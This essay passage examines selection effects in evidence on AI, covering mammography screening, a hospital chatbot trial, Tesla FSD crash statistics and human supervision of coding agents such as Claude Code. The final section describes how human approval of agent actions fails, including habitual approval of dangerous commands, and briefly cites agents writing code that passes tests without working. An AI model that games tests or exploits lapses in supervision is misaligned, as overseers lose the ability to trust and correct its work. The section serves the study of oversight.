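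PRAIM can't yet settle that, or show how many cancers radiologists missed, because Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Its strength is its range of sites, equipment and radiologists, whereas MASAI, as Miranda Gómez points out, tested one AI system in one country with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Neither study followed women long enough to measure deaths or tested whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it, a concern raised by a study of colonoscopy.

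Good average results can also hide harm to the women whose cancers the AI misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. PRAIM's counts may reflect the same over-reliance. Among scans that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

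That comparison is unadjusted and the numbers are small, so the shortfall of 16 is uncertain. The likely gain is much larger, because 204 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted an alert. Eisemann and colleagues write that all of these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be a slight overstatement, because the second radiologist might have spotted some of them. Even so, AI probably helped far more women in PRAIM than it harmed, though these were different women.

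### A chatbot for patients before the appointment

Patients can also bring AI into a consultation, whether or not the doctor uses it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Adults who booked an appointment online with any of 117 doctors were randomly assigned to receive a link to a medical chatbot or no link. The hospital also sent the link group a message encouraging them to use the chatbot. Patients booked about a day before the visit on average, and the visit lasted about nine minutes.

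Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1 per cent) of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link. Users were more likely to be young, male, employed and on their first visit of the study period. For each doctor, Chen and colleagues compared visits with the link to visits without it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
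| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

Overall, 87 per cent of visits led to a prescription and 23 per cent to a test. The effect on return visits is only marginally significant. The changes match the advice in the chat logs. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it nearly always added a warning, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Six widely used language models tended to give similar advice when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages. Some gave much less cautious advice about drugs, so another chatbot might change prescriptions by a different amount.

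Patients without a link could not open this chatbot, so the effect of use (−4.6 / 0.171 = −27 points for prescriptions) is the average effect on those who used it when offered. This estimate does not cover the other 83 per cent of visits, where patients ignored the link. Those patients were more often older, female, out of work or returning to the hospital. Someone returning for a repeat prescription may have little reason to question it, so prescriptions might fall by much less than 27 points if everyone used the chatbot. The experiment also left out children and the third of patients who came without booking online, and its results can't show how a chatbot affects people who seek one out on their own.

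An effect of 27 points is surprisingly large even for users, given how little most of them used the chatbot. The logs the researchers could match contain 1,192 patient messages from 956 visits, so in most of these visits the patient sent only one message. The encouraging message may also have prompted some patients who never opened the chatbot to question their doctor about drugs, which would violate the exclusion assumption. If this lowered prescriptions by one point across everyone who received the message, the estimated effect of use would be nearly six points too large. The effect of access doesn't depend on this assumption and is the better guide to what a hospital could expect from sending similar patients the same link and message.

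The fall in prescriptions and rise in tests were mostly among doctors who had told the researchers that they welcomed what patients learned elsewhere. Users were disproportionately young, male and employed, so Chen and colleagues worry that the benefits of such tools will go to people who are already better off. That worry assumes the changes were benefits, which the researchers decline to say. Fewer antibiotics may mean less overtreatment or more untreated infections, and more tests may find disease or waste money. The hospital's records of prescriptions, tests and return visits can't show which patients ended up healthier.

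## Tesla's crash rates when drivers choose where to switch the system on

Tesla drivers can switch Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on and off many times in one trip. FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on highways and city streets, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla publishes crash rates for miles driven with and without FSD, and claims a large safety benefit. Because drivers choose when to use FSD, the difference between the two rates partly reflects their choices.

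### How Tesla builds its figures

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 crashes in July 2026, more than in any earlier month, and that four of them were fatal. The count alone doesn't show whether the systems got worse or people used them more. To find out, an analyst has to divide the crashes by the miles driven with the system on (the exposure) and compare that rate with another group's.

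Tesla publishes the miles as well as the crashes. Early in 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in North America over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That gives

4,400 million miles / 830 = 5.3 million miles per major collision

The first two rows of the table show July figures from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). The last row shows an estimate from Tesla's safety page, which Electrek reported earlier in the year.

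| | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 717,000 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 | |

Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, work while a person drives. By these figures, cars using FSD travel about eight times as far between major collisions as cars driven by the average American, but only 2.5 times as far as other Teslas. Tesla advertises the larger ratio. By autumn it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to the critical blogger Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

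Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. In a minor collision, nothing goes off but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the preceding five seconds, so a crash counts against FSD if the driver takes control three seconds before impact but counts as manual driving if the driver does so ten seconds before.

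### The average American driver

Tesla estimates the average American's crash rate using government data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many of these crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the comparison counts milder crashes against the average driver than against FSD.

Reuters examined this mismatch in May 2026, in an investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy that Carrier Management (2026) republished. Tesla had been claiming that cars using FSD or Autopilot, its simpler highway system, travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator NHTSA, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting only crashes in which airbags deployed for both groups, and the ratio fell to about three. Two other researchers checked the result.

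Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the figure but kept the mismatch. Benedetti's correction would now change the average driver's rate from one major collision per 660,000 miles to roughly one per 2 million. That is close to the rate for manually driven Teslas, one per 2.2 million miles, and it would reduce FSD's advantage over the average driver from eightfold to less than threefold.

The age of the cars also favours Tesla. Reuters gives an average age of 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US vehicles, many of which lack automatic braking. Tesla's own data suggest how much this could matter. In 2025, its earliest cars, which have no active safety features, had 0.64 major collisions per million highway miles when driven manually, compared with 0.21 for manually driven Teslas with those features. FSD played no part in this threefold difference, though the owners and the cars probably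 differ in other ways too.

Splitting the national average into highway and city driving doesn't solve these problems. Government data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla split the average using the ratio of highway to city crashes in its own manually driven cars. The results contain no independent information about where other Americans crash.

Some severe crashes also destroy the equipment that would have reported them to Tesla. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he counts this as a bias in FSD's favour. The missing data does favour FSD in the comparison with the national average, but it should matter less when comparing Teslas with each other, because Tesla would lose data from manually driven cars in the same way.

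That second comparison is the one Koopman recommends for judging whether FSD is safer on than off. In Tesla's report of November 2025, cars using FSD on highways went 8.9 million miles between major collisions. The average American went 1.5 million, and manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million. Changing the comparison group reduces the advantage from 5.9 times to

8.9 / 5 = 1.8 times

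Koopman does not accept 1.8 as the true effect either, because drivers may use FSD on easier miles. Tesla agrees that the most direct comparison is with its own manually driven cars, and says the comparison with the national average only reinforces the result.

Even within Tesla's fleet, the definition of the comparison group can change the answer. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, traces how Tesla rewrote its past figures for Autopilot. For the first quarter of 2020 it had originally reported 21.4 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 44.1 without Autopilot but with active safety features, and 64.1 with neither. In January 2023 it combined the last two groups, and their joint rate came out at 61.3. If that is a weighted average of the two older rates, the share of manual miles driven with the safety features was

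(64.1 − 61.3) / (64.1 − 44.1) = 14 per cent

That is hard to believe, because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. In a survey of cars at service departments, 93 per cent of these systems were on. The revised Autopilot rate was 20.6, so manual driving now appeared to have 3 times as many crashes as Autopilot, up from 2.1 times in the original figures for cars with active safety features. Goodall suspects missing data or an unexplained classification method, and says the cars' safety can't be judged from these rates without more information. The current FSD figures avoid this problem by keeping the two manual groups separate.

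### Highways and city streets

Road type can make a useless system look good. Suppose highways have 1 crash per million miles and city streets have 4, whether or not the system is on. Drivers use the system for 90 per cent highway miles, while only 40 per cent of manual miles are on highways. The overall rates are then

system on: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 crashes per million miles

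The system looks more than twice as safe while changing nothing.

The problem was severe for Autopilot, which drivers used almost entirely on freeways until late 2022. Goodall argues that researchers can partly adjust for this with studies that record people's ordinary driving. For FSD, they can adjust more directly, because Tesla now publishes crashes and miles for four kinds of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025 and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

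| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collectors (busy town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

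Overall, manual driving had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as driving with FSD. If the miles driven with FSD on each kind of road had had the manual crash rate for that road, there would have been about 750 major collisions. There were 382, so adjusting for road type lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 2.0. Drivers' preference for using FSD on highways explains part of its advantage, but FSD had a lower rate on every kind of road.

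The same calculation also reduces FSD's advantage in Europe, where five countries had approved the system by June 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 12 crashes in 102.1 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times fewer crashes. Highways made up 64 per cent of the FSD distance and 45 per cent of the manual distance. At the manual crash rates for each type of road, the FSD distance would have produced about 40 crashes, which lowers the ratio to 3.4. Because there were only 12 FSD crashes, this estimate is imprecise, and chance could put the ratio between about 2 and 6.5.

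FSD can also appear to become less safe when people use it more in cities. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36 to 42 per cent between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and takes the growing number of crashes as evidence that safety is deteriorating. But that shift would have raised the overall crash rate by about 7 per cent even if the rate on each kind of road had stayed at its 2025 level. Only separate highway and city rates could show whether the software had become less safe.

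### Differences within the same kind of road

Within each of the four road types, drivers still have plenty of choice about when to use FSD. Tesla says it cannot currently separate its fleet's figures by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It acknowledges that these factors may influence when drivers use FSD, "introducing potential selection effects into the observational comparison", and says readers should not treat the results as causal estimates from a randomised experiment.

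Weather probably makes FSD look safer than it is. Tesla warns in its user manual that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade FSD's performance, and Koopman mentions reports of FSD switching itself off in sun glare. If drivers then take over, they drive the more dangerous stretch manually. Drivers may also take over in roadworks or heavy traffic because they don't trust the system there. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

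The effect of time of day is less clear. If people avoid using FSD at night, it drives in safer conditions than average. But some people may switch it on because they are tired, and Koopman describes anecdotal evidence that drunk drivers use it to get home. These drivers would make FSD's crash rate look worse, even if it drove more safely than they would have.

The age of the drivers could also bias the comparison either way. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, more careful drivers in wealthier areas with better roads. That would make FSD look safer, particularly against a national average that includes teenagers in old cars. But crash rates per mile rise again in old age. *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* (Stinson, 2026) reports that older drivers like the system. If the oldest drivers use it most, the comparison with other Tesla owners could understate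 its benefit.

The cars also differ slightly, because the FSD figures in Tesla's dashboard cover only vehicles with the newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group also includes older Teslas. This probably favours FSD, though far less than comparing it with 12-year-old cars does.

One of the dashboard's studies reduces the differences between owners and cars by comparing lane changes only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, Tesla recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99 per cent lower rate with FSD. On other roads, the rate was 95 per cent lower. These differences look too large to be due to the software alone, since minor collisions of all kinds on highways were only 52 per cent less frequent with FSD. The study doesn't account for differences in driving situations, and the same owner may let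 FSD change lanes on an open road but do it manually when a gap is closing or an exit is near.

A rough calculation shows how strong these hidden differences would have to be to account for the twofold gap that remains after adjusting for road type. Suppose 30 per cent of manual miles, but only 5 per cent of FSD miles, are in dangerous conditions. If FSD has no effect, those conditions would need to be six times as risky as ordinary ones:

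manual: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5

FSD: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25

That difference is large but possible. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which ordinary state highways had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the state's turnpike. Several smaller differences between drivers, cars and conditions could also add up. FSD with an attentive driver probably prevents some crashes, but these data do not show how many. Koopman is more sceptical and thinks a fair comparison could find FSD either safer or more dangerous than manual driving.

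### When the driver takes over

Tesla's five-second cutoff is shorter than the 30 seconds NHTSA uses when it requires manufacturers to report crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. Koopman points out that people can need much more than five seconds to react to an unexpected danger. If FSD gets a car into a dangerous situation and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual.

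This makes FSD look safer, mainly by lowering FSD's own rate, because the manual group has far more collisions. Moving 50 major collisions from manual driving to FSD in the 2025 data would raise FSD's rate by 13 per cent and lower the manual rate by only 0.4 per cent. But the five-second rule is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. To cancel the advantage that remains after adjusting for road type, about 370 more major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla attributed to FSD, would have to fall between five and 30 seconds after FSD was last on.

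A longer window would also count some crashes that drivers caused against FSD. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, describes a Tesla that left a street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house in June 2026. The driver had engaged FSD but apparently overrode it before the crash. No time limit can settle whether the car or the driver made the mistake, because investigators need to know what the car was doing when the driver intervened, and why.

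Tesla's crash data also do not show when a driver successfully intervenes. If FSD heads for a red light and the driver brakes in time, the statistics include only a few more safe miles with FSD on. These figures are appropriate for judging the car and driver together, which is how Tesla says people must use the system, but they would overstate how safe the car would be without a driver.

Tesla's fixed-route study gives some idea of how often drivers intervene. From June to November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly followed set routes through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla scored each junction, crossing or other feature as a separate test, which FSD failed if the driver had to take over. There were about 233,000 tests and no safety-critical events. FSD failed about 2,270 tests, or nearly four per trip. It failed 7 per cent of the tests at stop signs and 2.5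 per cent of those at traffic lights. One intervention may have counted as more than one failure, since a traffic light is often at a junction.

Fixing the routes stops drivers from saving FSD for easy roads, and Tesla presents the study as a partial answer to the selection problem. The study also reports results separately by weather and time of day. But it has no comparison group of people driving the same routes manually, and its drivers were trained to supervise the system. It therefore supports the claim that FSD can handle difficult streets under expert supervision more strongly than the claim that ordinary owners crash less when they use it.

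### Waymo chooses the area instead

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no driver can use the software only for the easy miles or take over just before a crash. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood they drive through, and uses the same crash definitions for both. Waymo also publishes its results in peer-reviewed journals, while Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

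An analysis by Teoh and colleagues (2026), cited in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that driverless Waymos were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is stronger evidence than Tesla's, because the decision about where Waymos drive doesn't change from moment to moment with the difficulty of the road.

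Waymo's crash rates are still subject to selection, but the company, rather than a driver, decides which cities to enter, which streets to serve and when conditions are good enough to operate. Comparing these rates with human crash rates on the same streets corrects for much of this selection, but it can't show how the cars would perform in places Waymo has avoided.

The definition of a crash can also bias comparisons. Jang found that about half of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human-driven cars. The driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Counting tow-away crashes creates the opposite bias, because operators tow driverless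 cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight.

Tesla's use of tow-away crashes makes FSD look better, but critics of Tesla can make similar mistakes. Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the rate of human drivers in similar conditions. But operators of automated taxis have to report many crashes too minor for a police report. If the human rate leaves out such crashes, the comparison makes the robotaxis look worse.

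### Data that would settle the question

On 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims and collect better data. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they repeat the criticisms of Tesla's crash definitions, comparison cars and five-second rule. They also criticise NHTSA for requiring manufacturers to report crashes but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA regards the crash reports as an early warning of defects and has said it did not design them for comparing safety records.

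The senators want companies to disclose miles driven, vehicles in use, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the methods behind any safety claim they make publicly. With that information, outsiders could repeat the road-type calculation for every manufacturer and extend it to weather and time of day. The senators also want reports of traffic violations and other dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash, which would reveal some of the mistakes that now go unnoticed because drivers correct them.

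Records of individual trips would be better still, because researchers could compare the same owner, in the same car, on the same road at the same hour, with and without FSD. To stop takeovers from moving crashes between the two groups, they could classify each stretch of road by whether FSD was on when the car entered it, even if the driver switched it on or off partway through. But drivers would still have chosen when to use FSD, sometimes for reasons that the records don't show.

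Tesla could also avoid those problems by giving a free year of FSD to randomly chosen owners who don't subscribe, then counting every major collision in their cars and in those of similar owners without the offer, regardless of who or what was driving. Neither the five-second rule nor drivers' reasons for using FSD on particular roads would then bias the comparison. The result would apply to owners whom a free year persuades to use FSD, not to those who already pay for it.

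Tesla is large enough to run such a trial. Suppose the offer led owners to use FSD for an extra 30 per cent of their miles, and FSD halved the crash rate on those miles. Access would then reduce major collisions by

0.3 × 50 = 15 per cent

Reliably detecting a reduction of that size would take about 650 major collisions in the group without the offer. At the manual rate of about 0.5 per million miles, that group would have to drive 1.3 billion miles, which 130,000 cars would cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. The group with the offer would need the same number of cars. Tesla has more than three million cars on US roads.

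## Who supervises coding agents and what they catch

A Tesla owner who switches on FSD also becomes its supervisor, whether or not they are good at noticing its mistakes. Similarly, a developer who gives a coding agent a task is usually the first person to check the result, and on a small project may be the only one. Voluntary use therefore determines who oversees AI as well as who benefits from it.

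### Why the average person's catch rate misleads

Suppose a company has equal numbers of novices and experts, who all produce the same amount of work. Novices use AI for 40 per cent of their output and catch 30 per cent of its errors. Experts use it for 20 per cent and catch 80 per cent. If the company tested everyone's ability to spot AI errors, it would find that the average person catches 55 per cent. But novices handle two-thirds of the AI output, so if AI makes errors at the same rate for everyone, the share that anyone catches is

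(40 × 30 + 20 × 80) / (40 + 20) = 47 per cent

In general, let u be the amount of AI output a person handles and c the share of its errors that person catches. Then

share of errors caught = E[u × c] / E[u] = E[c] + cov(u, c) / E[u]

The covariance, cov(u, c), is negative when heavier users are worse at checking. Here it is −0.025, so the share caught is 0.55 − 0.025 / 0.30, or 0.47. Testing a random sample of staff measures only E[c], which is 0.55 here.

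If the early users are experts, the bias is reversed, and early safety figures overstate how safe a later general release will be. The next table uses the same catch rates and covers 4,000 tasks, half of them done by novices. AI makes an error in a tenth of the tasks it is used for.

| | Early use, mostly by experts | After general release |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' share of work done with AI | 40% | 40% |
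| Novices' share of work done with AI | 5% | 40% |
| Tasks done with AI | 900 | 1,600 |
| AI errors | 90 | 160 |
| Errors caught | 74% | 55% |
| Errors missed | 23 | 72 |

The number of missed errors triples while AI use less than doubles, even though the AI is no worse and nobody has become more careless. Which pattern is more realistic depends on the workplace. At Microsoft, for example, newer developers were more eager to try Copilot.

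### What Claude Code's logs say about expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a language model read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. It applies to the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who has never written Python can rate as an expert by knowing exactly which rules an accounting script must enforce.

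Anthropic also had a model judge whether the user achieved what they set out to do. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained signs of failure such as errors, repeated attempts or complaints from the user.

| | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
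|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else.

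These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad type of occupation. But people chose whether to use Claude Code and which tasks to give it. Experts may know which tasks an agent handles well and do the others themselves, which would raise their success rate even if they were no better at supervising. Novices who failed early and gave up contribute few sessions, which would make the measured success rate for novices too high. Anthropic acknowledges that experts may pick different tasks and says its comparisons only partly account for this. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to assign the same tasks to people with different levels of expertise, or teach the subject to a random half of the participants.

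The measures of expertise and success also overlap. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user more, which makes the user look like a novice. Some of the relationship between expertise and success could therefore come from measuring both from the same transcript.

A more basic problem for oversight is that faulty code can count as a success in these logs, for example when a user misses a subtle error, accepts the program and thanks Claude for it. Anthropic cannot see what happened to the code afterwards, so the study can't show what share of errors anyone caught.

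It does give some idea of how much each user has to check. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. If novices and experts sent equal numbers of prompts, experts would be supervising

3,200 / (3,200 + 600) = 84 per cent

of the text. That is reassuring if experts check well. But each of them also has five times as much to read after every instruction.

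### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for moments when they need to step in instead of approving every step.

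That is plausible, but heavy users may have worked this way from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Tracking the same accounts from their first session would show whether people change their habits or whether people with certain habits keep using the tool.

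More interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before giving an instruction, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. The developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky because other research has found agents writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Dhanorkar and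 colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to have more trouble. The interviews can't show how common each practice is or how well it works.

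Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

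The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But its figures from ordinary use also suggest that users approve commands out of habit. They approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command, most of them presumably harmless, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to review a single substantial decision more carefully than many small ones.

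In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes, so this comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's crash rates. The experiment with testers is better evidence because it compared the check and people on identical commands.

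### Who inherits the checking

On larger projects somebody else reviews the code before it goes in, and that person is usually an expert. In the invented company, suppose experts also review all the novices' AI work and catch 80 per cent of the errors that novices missed. The share of novices' AI errors caught by someone rises from 30 to

30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86 per cent

and the share across the whole company rises from 47 to 84 per cent. But nobody knows beforehand which pieces contain the missed errors, so the experts have to read everything. The amount of AI output they check triples, from 20 to 60 units for each expert, and much of it comes from other people's decisions to use AI.

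Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The early version of Copilot that GitHub released in June 2021 officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,186 contributors who worked in those languages with 513 who worked in others, for a year before and after the release. They classed the quarter who had made the most commits beforehand as core contributors.

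After Copilot arrived, core contributors reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests and made 19 per cent fewer commits. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5 per cent more commits and submitted 17.7 per cent more pull requests. Across projects, contributors had to revise pull requests 2.4 per cent more often before reviewers accepted them.

The study has some weak points. Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, only who worked in a language it supported. And the 19 per cent fall may be partly regression to the mean, as with Alibaba's top agents. The text says that the researchers estimated each group separately, which would deal with this. But the equations they give use one time trend for everybody, and the 19 per cent matches what their model for all contributors together implies:

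0.142 − 0.357 = −0.215 on a logarithmic scale, or −19 per cent

The researchers estimate that a core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. The extra reviewing alone could hardly explain the drop in commits.

A return to normal after a busy year is less likely to explain the rise in reviews, because it would tend to reduce reviewing too. But the rise is small, and the difference between core and other contributors is significant only at the 10 per cent level. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) also found an increase, in a larger sample of 7,637 projects. Core developers' reviews rose by about 6 per cent in total after Copilot, but by only 1.6 per cent per person, because more core developers took part in reviewing. On this evidence, the work moved towards experienced people, but early Copilot added little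 to each person's load.

Both studies are about autocomplete, but an agent can produce far more code for someone else to read. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a large number of poor AI-generated reports took up their time. The senders either had not checked the reports or had not been able to.

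Projects can also use AI for some of the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's AI reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the final decision to a human maintainer. Projects that adopted it processed pull requests from people faster. But the quicker reviewing seems to have attracted more submissions, which rose sharply at first, as did maintainers' review work. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests while automated accounts kept submitting more, and the automated submissions took longer to review.

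### Whether experts catch more

In the invented company, experts catch 80 per cent of errors and novices catch 30 per cent. The real gap is uncertain and depends on whether expertise means knowing about AI or knowing the task.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer.

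People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the result for the most knowledgeable people depends on a small group, as only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

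Participants who had done better in five practice rounds also changed their answers less. Those with no correct practice answers did so over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, and those with five did so 18 per cent of the time. But the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(5 × 0.53 × 0.47) = 1.12

and the actual figure was 1.21, so about 85 per cent of the variation in scores was chance. Participants saw after each practice round whether they had been right. The comparison therefore says more about people who had just been told they were doing well than about people with real skill.

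People who change their answers less often are not necessarily better at catching errors, because someone who ignores all advice rejects good advice too. Alibaba's top customer service agents, for example, used fewer suggestions overall but were not much better at avoiding the ones that didn't fit the case. The aircraft study found one sign of discernment. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

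Knowing a subject probably helps people spot mistakes about it, and the Claude Code logs are consistent with this. But none of these studies measures how many of an agent's errors experts and novices catch in their own work. The professional testers' 13.6 per cent is a reason not to assume that qualified people are looking for errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must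 support them.

As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether, and in what form, the postponement became law. Ordinary software development is not on the high-risk list, so using a coding agent does not by itself require a company to appoint a qualified overseer.

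Dhanorkar and colleagues object that rules like these assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Developers of agents tend to provide the chance to intervene, through pause buttons and approval requests, and to neglect the other three.

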